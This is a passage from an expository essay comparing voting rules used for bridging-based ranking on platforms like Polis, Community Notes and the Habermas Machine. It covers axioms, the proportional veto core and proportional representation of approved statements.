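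Reinforcement has a similar effect for ranked ballots. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that only positional scoring rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and a continuity condition, as recounted in *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024). These rules, such as the Borda count, give points to each position on a ballot and add up each option's points. In both settings, reinforcement favours rules in which each ballot contributes points independently of the others. A bridging rule has to compare ballots to find out whether an option's supporters usually disagree.

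### Monotonicity

A winning option should not lose because someone who had rejected it now approves it. Approval voting and the fixed-group rules meet this condition because the new approval raises the winner's approval rate in one group, lowers it in none, and doesn't change any other option's score.

Choosing the winner by pairwise disagreement can break monotonicity with as few as eight voters. One person approves x and y, a second approves only x, and six others approve only z. The two supporters of x disagree about y, and the six supporters of z agree on everything, so x wins by 1 to 0. Then one of the six decides to approve x as well:

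| Option | Disagreements before | Disagreements after |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 5 |

The new supporter of x disagrees with x's other two supporters about z, and with one of them about y, which adds three to x's score. But they now also disagree about x with the five others who approve z, which adds five to z's score, so the extra approval for x makes z the winner.

A new approval never lowers an option's own score, because the existing approvers all agree about that option and the new one only adds pairs. Approving x can hurt x only by raising its rivals' scores, so the harm depends on how a platform uses the scores. Approving x can't stop x from being published if the platform publishes every statement above a fixed score, but it can if the platform publishes only the top statement.

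### Other options and clones

When groups are labelled, the minimum and the product score each option using only the votes for that option, as approval voting does. Organizers can therefore add, delete or duplicate other options without changing that option's score. This property makes approval voting independent of losers (removing a losing option doesn't change the winners) and of clones (adding an exact copy of an option doesn't help or hurt the original or its rivals).

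A score that measures disagreement from the votes loses both properties. Suppose there are four people and four options. Persons 1 and 2 approve x, 1 and 3 approve z, 2 and 4 approve y, and 3 and 4 approve v. Each option's two approvers disagree about two other options, so all four options tie with a score of 2. Now someone submits an exact copy of y, and the same two people approve it. Persons 1 and 2 disagree about the copy, and so do persons 3 and 4, so the scores of x and v rise to 3. The scores of y and z stay at 2, so y, which had tied for first, now loses.

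In the four-statement example, the seven extra statements that would make D win are in effect copies of A. All seven would lose, because A's approvers agree about every one of them, but deleting them would make C the winner again.

Polis is open to the same problem through its clusters, because each comment influences the map from which the software draws its groups. To check their own code, Blair and colleagues recomputed the scores for a Polis conversation with 371 comments. They reproduced Polis's scores exactly when they used the groups it had reported. When they used groups from their own clustering of the same votes, one comment's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two rankings remained similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They changed the clustering method rather than the list of comments, so the check doesn't measure the effect of clones, but it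 does show how sensitive an individual score can be to the grouping.

### Arrow's version of independence

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is more demanding than independence of losers. It requires the collective order of x and z to depend only on how each person compares the two. With yes/no preferences, someone who approves both options and someone who approves neither are both indifferent between them, so replacing one person with the other should leave the order of x and z unchanged.

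Approval voting satisfies the condition because such a change moves both totals by the same amount. The fixed-group rules violate it, even though each option's score depends only on its own votes. Suppose seven people in group two who approve both B and D withdraw both approvals. B's rate in group two falls from 0.55 to 0.375, which becomes its minimum. D's rate there falls from 0.80 to 0.625, but its minimum is still its 0.40 in group one. D therefore overtakes B under the minimum rule, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

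The product rule's ranking can be reversed from the other side. If five of the people in group one who approve everything withdraw their approval of B and D, B overtakes D, with 616 cross-group pairs to D's 608. Pairwise disagreement violates the condition more directly, because people can change the order of x and z by changing their votes on a third option.

Maniquet and Mongin (2014) prove in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* that, among rules that turn yes/no preferences over at least three options into a collective ranking, only approval voting satisfies Arrow's independence, anonymity, weak Pareto and Pareto indifference together. (Pareto indifference means that two options tie if every voter is indifferent between them.) Any other such rule must have this failure or break another of the four axioms. The minimum and the product break independence and anonymity. Pairwise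 disagreement satisfies anonymity but breaks independence, and it also breaks weak Pareto when all ballots are identical.

Maniquet and Mongin's second theorem makes the failure look less serious. It shows that no rule that sorts options into only two classes can meet the conditions that approval voting meets as a ranking. Many platforms use such a two-class output, sorting statements into accepted and not accepted. Suppose approval voting reports only the winners, and one person approves only x while another approves only z. Then x and z win and y doesn't. If the first person also approves z, then z wins alone, and x drops into the same class as y. The collective verdict on x against y has changed although neither person's view of that pair has, so approval voting itself fails Arrow's test when it reports only winners.

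### Strategyproofness

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by voting insincerely. Approval voting is strategyproof when people have yes/no preferences. A sincere voter approves every option they like and no others. Any other ballot can only take votes from options they like or give votes to options they dislike, and neither change can replace a disliked winner with a liked one.

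The guarantee disappears once people distinguish between the options they approve. In the four-statement example, C beats A by 66 to 60, and everyone in group one prefers A. If seven of those who approve only A and C stopped approving C, A would win by 60 to 59. Peters notes that three levels of preference are enough for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to apply again. The theorem shows that under every reasonable rule for three or more options, people can sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

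The yes/no assumption is also open to doubt because the result depends on where people set their thresholds. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, following Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, gives a case in which the same five voters' grades elect one candidate if approval means "at least acceptable" and the other if it means "at least good". The objection also applies to bridging rules that use approval ballots.

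When yes/no preferences describe voters fairly well, the argument for approval voting also applies to the minimum and product rules with labelled groups, because an approval can raise only the score of the option that receives it. But people might gain by misreporting their group. A vote that counts for 1.7 points in the larger group would count for 2.5 in the smaller one, so organizers who rely on people to report their own group need some way to confirm it when the stakes are high.

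Scores that infer viewpoints from votes are different because each vote both supports or rejects an option and helps determine which options' supporters count as opponents of each other. A person may therefore have a reason to cast a vote for its effect on who counts as an opponent. In the eight-voter example, z won because one of its supporters added an approval for x. If that person actually disliked x, they gained by voting insincerely.

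The same concern applies when a statistical model infers viewpoints. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the core Community Notes model, a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, and that inferring viewpoints from past ratings gives raters reasons to vote strategically. It reports that X has deployed mitigations.

In *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, Vorsatz (2007) proves that approval voting is the only rule for yes/no preferences that is anonymous, neutral, strategyproof and strictly monotone. Strict monotonicity means roughly that extra support also breaks ties. A bridging rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and always responds to extra support, must therefore sometimes reward insincere voting, whatever its formula. Rules that use labelled groups escape this only by giving up anonymity.

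### Which failures matter

Endriss argues that no axiom is an absolute requirement, and that reinforcement is the wrong one to demand when the aim is to find divisive proposals. In his example, six people all rank proposal a first, and between them rank the other three in every possible order. Another six all rank a last, also with the other three in every order. Within each group, a is the only proposal on which everyone agrees. Among all twelve people it is the most divisive, since half rank it first and half rank it last. A measure that satisfied reinforcement could not identify a as the most divisive.

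The case against requiring reinforcement is equally good for bridging. An option can have even support across a divide in the whole electorate without having it in any part. But because bridging fails reinforcement, organizers can't work out a national result from the local winners and have to pool the ballots. They also have to decide which electorate matters. If each town will act on its own statement, x is the better choice in both, and z's success in the pooled vote is irrelevant.

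Violating the majority criterion on yes/no preferences also follows from bridging's aim, because a rule that always favored the option with more supporters couldn't give weight to who those supporters are. But the aim doesn't justify every violation, since ten scattered approvals barely count as diverse approval. A minimum level of approval, like the threshold Konya and colleagues set, would keep options with so little support from winning.

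Designers can choose whether a bridging rule satisfies anonymity, because pairwise disagreement satisfies it and still rewards varied support. Giving it up is easier to justify in a negotiation between two recognized sides than in an open consultation where people can choose their group.

The failure of monotonicity is harder to defend, because a participant whose support for a statement caused it to lose would have a fair complaint. The person who approved both x and z gave each a new link to the other's supporters, which explains why z's score rises but not why it should rise by more than x's. A sensible use of pairwise disagreement would be to select statements above a threshold, or to produce a shortlist for a second vote, rather than to declare a single winner.

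Sensitivity to clones seems the most serious failure for platforms where anyone can submit a statement. Some dependence on other options is unavoidable, because without labels the other votes are the only evidence of who disagrees with whom. But a rule could avoid counting the same disagreement several times by counting each distinct split once, so that exact copies would have no effect. Such a rule would violate election additivity, the axiom that forces the mean-split form, and a paraphrase that even one voter judged differently could still be counted separately. Having moderators merge near-duplicates is a better safeguard, though it makes them partly responsible for the ranking.

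Strategyproofness matters more in some settings than in others. Few people will study the formula before voting on local transport, but on a public platform that determines what millions of readers see, some users have a lasting incentive to study it.

The table's entries for the minimum and the product assume labelled groups and complete ballots. If the groups are computed from the votes instead, both rules may lose strategyproofness and independence of other options.

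| Axiom | Approval voting | Minimum rule | Product rule | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Holds | Fails across groups | Fails across groups | Holds |
| Neutrality | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Dominance: a superset of approvers never scores lower | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Weak Pareto: approval by all beats approval by none | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails if all ballots are identical |
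| Majority criterion, with rankings | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The winner loses no head-to-head contest, with yes/no preferences | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reinforcement | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Monotonicity of the winner | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Independence of losers and clones | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Arrow's independence, with yes/no preferences | Holds for the full ranking | Fails | Fails | Fails |
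| Strategyproofness, with yes/no preferences | Holds | Holds for votes, not for group labels | Holds for votes, not for group labels | Fails |

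## Bridging and consensus: unanimity, supermajorities and the minority veto

None of the axioms in that table stops a rule from choosing a statement that a large minority would never accept. Protection against this is usually called "consensus", and Polis calls its product score group-aware consensus, but the word has at least four meanings. It can mean that everyone approves a statement, that some large share of voters does, that the statement has a high bridging score, or that no coalition has both the size and the agreement needed to block it. B, the minimum rule's winner, fails the last condition, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981.

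### Unanimity and quotas

Under unanimity, each person can veto any statement, so no statement in the four-statement example passes. A supermajority quota requires approval from only a fixed share of the voters, q. With q at two-thirds, all four statements still fail, although C misses by a single vote. With q at 60%, A and C pass.

A quota of q protects a united minority only if the minority makes up more than 1 − q of the voters. Group two is exactly 40% of the voters, so it can't stop A under a 60% quota, even though none of its members approves A. Under a two-thirds quota, at least 34 of 100 voters must reject a statement to stop it, so 34 people who reject everything can stop every statement. Whether those 34 are a bloc or have nothing in common makes no difference, because only the approval total counts.

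### The proportional veto core

Moulin let veto power grow with a coalition's size instead of switching on at a threshold. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) explain in *Computing the proportional veto core*, a coalition T can veto

v(T) = (m × |T| / n, rounded up) − 1

options, where m is the number of options, n the number of voters and |T| the number of people in the coalition. In the four-statement example, group one can veto two statements and group two can veto one.

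A coalition blocks option x if all its members prefer the same set of options to x, and the coalition could veto everything outside that set. It has this veto power when the set's share of all the options exceeds the share of voters outside the coalition. The options that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core.

| Statement | Coalition | Statements it prefers | Their share of all four | Share to exceed | Blocked? |
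|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Group two | D, B, C | 75% | 60% | Yes |
| B | Group one | A, C | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| C | Group one | A | 25% | 40% | No |
| C | Group two | D, B | 50% | 60% | No |
| D | Group one | A, C, B | 75% | 40% | Yes |

The two groups rank the statements in opposite orders, so no statement ranks above another on ballots from both groups. This means a coalition with members from both can't block anything, and C is therefore the whole core.

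The minority vetoes A, and the majority, which has a larger veto, blocks B and D. Ianovski and Kondratev motivate the core by asking how many people would find an outcome unacceptable. But 33 of the 60 people who block B also approve it. They all prefer A and C to B, and a ranking can't show whether someone finds an option unacceptable or just likes others more.

The result depends on the sizes of the groups. If the groups were equal, B and C would both be in the core. If group one has between 50% and 75% of the voters, only C is in the core, and above 75%, only A is. The core moves towards group one's favourite as that group grows, much as a negotiated settlement might.

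Moulin proved that the core is never empty, and that no other anonymous way of distributing veto power can guarantee a smaller non-empty core. A procedure that Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978 shows why at least one option always survives. Each of n voters proposes one option, which together with the status quo makes n + 1 options. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, until one is left.

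Suppose a coalition of k voters all prefer every option in some set to the survivor. Each of them struck out an option while the survivor was still available, so each struck out something they liked less than the survivor. Those k options and the survivor all lie outside the set, so the set has at most n − k of the n + 1 options. That is a smaller share of the options than the other n − k voters are of all n voters, so the coalition can't block the survivor.

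Mueller's procedure isn't anonymous, since the order of turns can change the winner. Ianovski and Kondratev remove the turn order by having everyone "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed. In the example, group one eats D and then B, while group two eats A and starts on C. C wins because it is the last to disappear.

The core often contains several options. With many voters, few options and random rankings, it contains half of the options on average. It is then better for narrowing the options than for picking a winner, which requires a second rule, such as choosing the option in the core with the highest Borda count.

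### How the four meanings come apart

A statement that everyone approves passes any quota and gets the top score under the minimum and product rules, but it can still be outside the core. Suppose all 100 people approve both x and y but prefer y. Then everyone together blocks x, so neither passing a quota nor getting a high bridging score guarantees that a statement is in the core.

The core, in turn, guarantees neither of them. Suppose the people in the four-statement example keep their rankings but approve only their first choice. C then has no approvals, but it is still the only statement in the core, because the core doesn't depend on approvals.

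Quotas and bridging scores can also give different results. If group one had 80 members and only they approved A, A would pass a two-thirds quota with a bridging score of zero. B has the best minimum score in the original example but only 55% approval, so it would fail that quota. If an option's minimum or product score is t, at least a share t of all voters approve it, so a bridging winner can miss a quota only when the quota is higher than its score.

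### The Habermas Machine's voting rule

The choice between these meanings now matters in practice because language models write many candidate statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system, the Habermas Machine. Participants, usually in groups of five, write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts possible group statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

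The voting rule is the Schulze method, which the designers chose because identical copies of a statement don't split its vote. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the system first applies it to the predicted rankings to select the best of 16 drafts. After four rounds of this, the participants rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method selects one.

The same paper objects that Schulze is majoritarian. Schulze elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and if more than half the voters rank some set of options above all the others, the winner comes from that set. In the four-statement example, it would elect A, which forty people rank last.

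Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, found that minority views influenced the group statements when they compared the statements' wording with participants' own opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly by each side's size, and that the versions revised after criticism gave the minority more weight than its size warranted. But these are averages over many small groups, so they don't guarantee the minority influence in any particular group. Outside judges also thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, and saw no difference in whether the minority's view was included.

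The designers say the rule can be adjusted and could be used to deliberately amplify minority voices. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes replacing it with a rule that selects from the proportional veto core. Polis and Remesh protect only the groups they have identified, whereas the core's guarantee covers every possible coalition. If 30% of participants all prefer the same set of statements to x, and that set contains more than 70% of the statements, x can't win, even if no one had identified those participants as a group.

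The guarantee applies only if the coalition agrees on what is better. The 45 people who don't approve B come from both groups, and there is no statement they all prefer to B, so the core guarantee doesn't cover them. Pairwise disagreement ignores this difference between a bloc and scattered objectors.

### Choosing from endless statements

A model can generate statements without limit, so "a share of the options" needs a new meaning. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* measures a set of statements by the probability that the generator produces one of them. It also adds a margin, ε, to what a coalition needs, so that the preferred set's probability must exceed

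1 − |T|/n + ε

Without the margin, the core could be empty. For example, if everyone prefers each statement on an endless list to the one before it, everyone would block each statement in favor of the next.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it, and it measures how far the statement is from the core. With the four statements equally likely, the critical ε is 0 for C, 0.10 for B, 0.15 for A and 0.35 for D. By this measure, the product rule's winner is worse common ground than the majority's favourite.

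The paper uses a version of Mueller's procedure to find a statement close to the core. The procedure starts with a random sample of statements. A randomly chosen voter strikes out the remaining statement they consider worst, then another random voter does the same, until one is left. For a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula calls for about 10,800 statements and as many strikes, regardless of the size of the population.

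A sample of 30 statements would contain a suitable one with 95% probability, but recognizing it is difficult. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of statements that grows with 1/ε². Suppose half the voters prefer one statement, half prefer another, and the generator produces one of them slightly more often. The more frequent statement is the better choice by this definition, and identifying it takes as many samples as detecting a slight bias in a coin.

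Nobody can pick the worst of 10,000 statements, and replacing the strikes would take about 58 million pairwise comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the answers, so the guarantee would hold for the predicted preferences.

The experiments used much smaller samples. On each of six topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules saw only 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated each winner's critical ε among the full hundred:

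| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption (the "eating" rule) | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

The standard rules came out in the same order on data from real elections. Plurality, which counts only first choices, did worse than a random pick on all six topics. Schulze did several times worse than veto by consumption, but its average on abortion was only about one percentage point from the core. The test also measures exactly what veto by consumption is designed to achieve. The case against Schulze therefore depends more on profiles like the four-statement example, where it misses by 15 points, than on these averages.

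Language models that wrote common-ground statements did well with the mixed population. When the voters were all conservatives, a model given the 20 statements and everyone's rankings scored 0.198 on abortion, where lower is better. A random statement scored 0.175, and veto by consumption scored 0.0013. The common-ground positions that models produce seem to suit the general public and can fail for a group with different views.

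### Who decides what counts as an option

Because a group's veto power is a share of the options, adding options changes which ones it can block. Ianovski and Kondratev give a case in which 60 people rank a over b over c and 40 rank b over c over a. The core selects b, but without c it would select a, even though everybody prefers b to c. Similarly, adding two copies of A to the four-statement example would remove C from the core and leave only A.

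*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* defends this sensitivity. Suppose a generator produces 99 neutral summaries and one insult aimed at a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method ignores copies, so the insult wins if voters see the summaries as interchangeable. Under the core, any coalition of more than 1% of the voters that prefers the summaries can block the insult.

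The defence works only if the generator is fair, since whoever configures it distributes the veto power. The paper acknowledges that voters would need to find the distribution acceptable, and suggests writing each statement from the perspective of a randomly drawn voter. This would also limit flooding, because a side's share of the statements would follow its share of the voters.

### A veto for approval ballots

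Bridging platforms mostly collect approvals, but the core is defined on rankings. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show that turning approvals into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can leave only an alternative that nobody approves in the core. Suppose there are four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and three voters approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If ties are broken so that the first voter ranks d last, the second ranks c last and the third ranks b last, the core contains only alternative a.

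One alternative gives more power to flexible voters, those who approve a larger share of the options. It requires that if every member of a large enough group approves at least a share s of the options, at least one member approves the winner. No rule can guarantee this for every group with less than 1 − s of the voters. Approval voting guarantees it only for groups with more than 1/(1 + s) of the voters. When s is one half, approval voting protects groups larger than two-thirds of the voters, while the best possible rule protects any group larger than half.

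The best rule weights each approval by 1/(1 − f), where f is the voter's flexibility, the share of options they approve. (Voters who approve everything are left out, since they don't affect the comparison.) Equivalently, each voter gives 1/(1 − f) penalty points to every option they don't approve, and the option with the fewest points wins. With m options and n voters, each voter gives m points in total, so the winner gets at most n. Each voter with flexibility of at least s who rejects the winner gave it at least 1/(1 − s) points, so there are at most (1 − s) × n such voters.

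In the four-statement example, C wins under this rule with 126 points, followed by B with 104, A with 86 and D with 81. B moves up to second because many of its approvers approve three statements.

Blair and colleagues started their work on bridging from this idea but abandoned it as unsuitable for deliberation platforms. On Polis, people could reasonably submit both a claim and its opposite. If the list included the negation of every statement on it, each consistent voter would approve exactly half the list. Everyone would then be equally flexible, every approval would get the same weight, and the rule would become approval voting.

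Halpern and colleagues see a related problem in elections. If one party runs 20 candidates and another runs two, the first party's supporters will approve more names without being any more open-minded. Halpern and colleagues think rewarding flexibility makes more sense when a community is choosing a project to fund. On a platform with open submissions, a side could gain weight by writing more statements that its own supporters approve.

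### Vetoes and the status quo

Unanimity and quotas favour people who prefer the status quo, because nothing changes unless a proposal gets enough votes. This is a common objection to vetoes. Even where every member must keep a veto, unanimity may be the wrong rule. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) proposes majority rule with veto power, under which a member can express doubt by voting against a reform without vetoing it. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* explains that when members will have incomplete private information about the reform, all of them would choose this rule over unanimity before learning that information.

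The proportional veto core treats the status quo like any other option, so coalitions can block it too. When the only options are a reform and the status quo, a coalition needs more than half the voters to block either one, so the core follows majority rule.

With more options, a minority can weaken a reform but can't prevent one. Suppose the list contains the status quo and nine reforms of increasing strength, and that 60% of voters prefer stronger reforms while 40% prefer weaker ones. The majority blocks the status quo and the four weakest reforms, and the minority blocks the three strongest, so the fifth and sixth reforms remain.

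People can also organize change by looking for agreement. In *United for change*, Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2024) model people who form coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo, and identify conditions under which the process ends with the most widely supported proposal. The objection that requiring agreement favors the status quo still applies to platforms that publish only what passes a threshold. When a note fails on Community Notes, the original post stays as it was, which favors the post's author.

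### Justified conflict

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) worries that a system that optimizes for bridging would treat dissent as a fault to remove. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should soften alarming news to appeal to more people, and argues that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary". An article in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that the friction the Habermas Machine removes is how people come to understand each other's values. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never held that deliberation should aim at consensus.

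In the four-statement example, D is group two's first choice, and 80% of its members approve of it. Suppose D describes a wrong that group one has done to group two. Group one can block it, and the core leaves group two with C, which only 30% of its members approve of. Proportional vetoes protect a minority from its worst outcome, but they give the larger group a larger veto, which it can use to keep the minority's main complaint from being heard.

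One reply is that people sometimes have to act together. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* describes a school of thought in which the purpose of argument is to resolve disagreement, because groups need to align their beliefs before they can cooperate. The parties to a ceasefire or a budget have to settle on a single text, and they can use a rule to choose it without implying that their dispute is over.

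This objection is much stronger against a social media feed that ranks by bridging than against a consultation, because the feed pushes losing statements such as D out of sight. A consultation can publish D next to C, with each group's approval rate. Tessler and colleagues note that platforms such as Polis and Remesh already highlight points of division as well as agreement.

### Vague winners

If a statement only has to be acceptable to everyone, the safest wording may be one that commits nobody to anything. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, although the statements from their small groups were informative.

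*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested whether vagueness wins support from both sides. It treats a policy as ambiguous if people disagree about what the policy would permit in particular cases. For each case, the measure calculates 4p(1 − p), where p is the average judgment that the policy permits it. The result is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 when opinion is evenly balanced. The ambiguity score is the average of these values over all the cases. Language models generated the cases and simulated the people judging them.

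The researchers applied this measure to four Polis conversations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate, and scored bridging with the minimum rule. Ambiguity had no significant association with bridging in any of the four. Changing how many votes a statement needed for inclusion didn't produce a stable positive association either.

They also examined statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, using only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal. As statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed.

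These results count against the idea that vague statements bridge better, but the measure of vagueness is fairly rough. In the one comparison with human judges, on 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.48. Participants also wrote the Polis statements themselves, and they had no particular reason to search for the wording that would offend the fewest people, as an optimizing system might.

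Approval ballots make such a search easier, because someone who agrees slightly and someone who agrees strongly may cast the same vote. Rankings give some protection, because a platitude that all 100 people approve still falls outside the core if 60 of them rank the same half of the list above it.

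## Bridging and proportional representation: one shared statement or a fair set

No statement in the four-statement example satisfies more than 66 of the 100 people. Choosing both A and D leaves out only the eight people who approve nothing, but A scores zero under both fixed-group bridging rules.

Bridging selects options that people on opposing sides support. Proportional representation selects a set of options that includes something for each sizable group, much as a party with 30% of the vote gets about 30% of the seats. An option that only one side likes has no value for bridging but may be needed in a fair set. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that using approval ballots to pick a handful of comments is the same problem as electing a committee, so the theory of committee elections applies to platforms like Polis and Remesh.

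### Justified representation

With n voters and k places, a group of n/k people is large enough to claim one place. If at least n/k people all approve the same option, justified representation requires that at least one of them approves something in the chosen set.

The condition requires only one satisfied member per group, but it applies to every such group, including those made up entirely of people who got nothing. To test a set, it is therefore enough to look at the people who approve none of the chosen options. The set satisfies justified representation exactly when no option has the approval of at least n/k of them.

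Choosing the top k options by bridging score can fail this test. Suppose there are 100 people in two groups of 50, and four places to fill:

| Statement | Approvers in group one | Approvers in group two | Lowest group approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four shared statements | 5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| P | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The same ten people approve all four shared statements. The minimum rule and the product rule both fill all four places with these statements, so the other 90 people get none they approve. Of those 90, 45 approve P and the other 45 approve Q. Each group was owed a representative, because any 25 people who approve a common statement are owed one.

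The rules go wrong because they score each statement separately, so they count the same ten people in full four times. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts that both sets of fans like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, a bridging feed may fill up with posts about him.

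Pairwise disagreement avoids the problem in this profile. P's approvers include five people who approve the shared statements and 45 who don't, which makes 900 disagreements, compared with 50 among the approvers of a shared statement. P and Q therefore take the first two places. But pairwise disagreement can leave a united bloc without any statement it approves. In the earlier profile, 60 people approve only x, the other 40 approve z, and 20 of those 40 also approve t. If ten of the people who approve t and ten of those who approve z but not t also approve a further option u, then z and either t or u fill two places, and neither is approved by any of the 60.

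Approval voting has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues observe that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most approved comments may contain nothing from the second set.

### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting scores whole sets instead of single options. It builds on ideas that the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele published in 1895. The score of a set W is

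the sum, over all voters i, of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j(i)

where j(i) is the number of options in W that voter i approves. A voter who approves none of them adds nothing. The rule picks the set of k options with the highest score.

Proportional approval voting counts the first selected option a person approves as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on, which produces proportional results. Suppose 60 people approve one list of ten options, 40 people approve a different list of ten, and there are ten places. Approval voting gives all ten places to the first list. Under proportional approval voting, a sixth option from the first list adds 60/6 = 10 to the score and a seventh would add only 60/7 ≈ 8.6, while a fourth option from the second list adds 40/4 = 10, so the places divide six to four.

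In the four-statement example, with two places, the scores are:

| Pair | People who approve at least one | People who approve both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 92 | 24 | 104 |
| C and D | 86 | 36 | 104 |
| A and C | 72 | 54 | 99 |
| A and B | 82 | 33 | 98.5 |
| B and C | 76 | 45 | 98.5 |
| B and D | 65 | 46 | 88 |

B and D have the two highest scores under both the minimum and the product rules, but they make the worst pair because they mostly please the same people. Approval voting and both mean-split scores would pick A and C, which leaves 28 of the 40 people in group two without a statement they approve of.

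Justified representation rules out none of these pairs, because with two places only groups of at least 50 have a claim to representation. Proportional approval voting also satisfies a stronger condition called extended justified representation. This condition requires that if a group is large enough for ℓ places and agrees on at least ℓ options, at least one member approves at least ℓ of the chosen options.

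Finding the highest-scoring set is computationally hard in general, but if we start from any set and swap options until no swap raises the score by enough, the result still has these guarantees. Another method adds one option at a time, always the one that raises the score most. In the example, it picks C, D, A and B, in that order.

The one-at-a-time method produces a ranking, which suits a platform that can't know how far down people will read. In *Proportional Rankings*, Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016) look for rankings in which the top k options are roughly proportional for every k. In their example, half the population approves the first hundred of 300 options, 30% approves the next hundred and 20% approves the last hundred. Ranking by approvals fills the first hundred places with options that the other half of the population doesn't approve. They also show that perfect proportionality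 at every cut-off is sometimes impossible, so they measure how close a ranking comes.

### Balanced representation and generated statements

Under justified representation, a group has no further claim once each member approves one of the chosen options. This can leave a large group underrepresented, as an example in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows. Scaled up to 90 people and three places, the example has sixty people who approve the same two statements and thirty who approve two others. Choosing one statement that the sixty approve and both that the thirty approve satisfies justified representation, although two-thirds of the people get one-third of the places.

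Their balanced justified representation rules this out. It requires that each person can be matched to one chosen statement, with about n/k people per statement, so that no group of n/k people who all approve the same statement are all matched to statements they reject. In the example, each statement must be matched to 30 people. Thirty of the sixty would therefore be matched to a statement they reject, even though they all approve another one, so the set fails. Any set that satisfies the balanced version also satisfies the ordinary one, because people who approve nothing in the set will reject whichever statement they are matched to.

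The balanced version also favours specific statements over compromises. Suppose two statements are to be chosen for two people. Each person rates their own favourite 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate two compromise statements 2. Extended justified representation, adapted to ratings by adding them up, requires the two compromises, since they give each person a total of 4 rather than 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two favourites. Fish and colleagues prefer that result because a list of vague, inoffensive statements would reveal little about how opinion is distributed.

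They use a language model to write the statements:

1. Find the statement that some n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible, judging by the lowest rating among them.
2. Add it to the set, and match it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Remove those people and repeat until the places are full.

To see why this works, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement at 5 or more. Just before the procedure first removes one of them, the whole group is still present, so the statement it has just found must have n/k ratings of at least 5. The removed person therefore gets a statement they rate at 5 or more.

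With one place, the first step looks for the statement whose lowest rating among all participants is highest, which is maximin over individuals. Adding places reduces the number of people each statement has to satisfy, so the same procedure can look for one common statement or several distinct positions.

In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues generated five statements from the views of 100 US residents, then matched the statements to equal groups within a new sample of 100 people. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The formal guarantee assumes that the model finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly, but GPT-4o's predictions in the trial were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

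In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the balanced condition to statements of different lengths. They argue that giving opposing views equal space can mislead readers if far more people hold one of them, so they ask that the space for each view reflect how common it is.

### The rules compared on real votes

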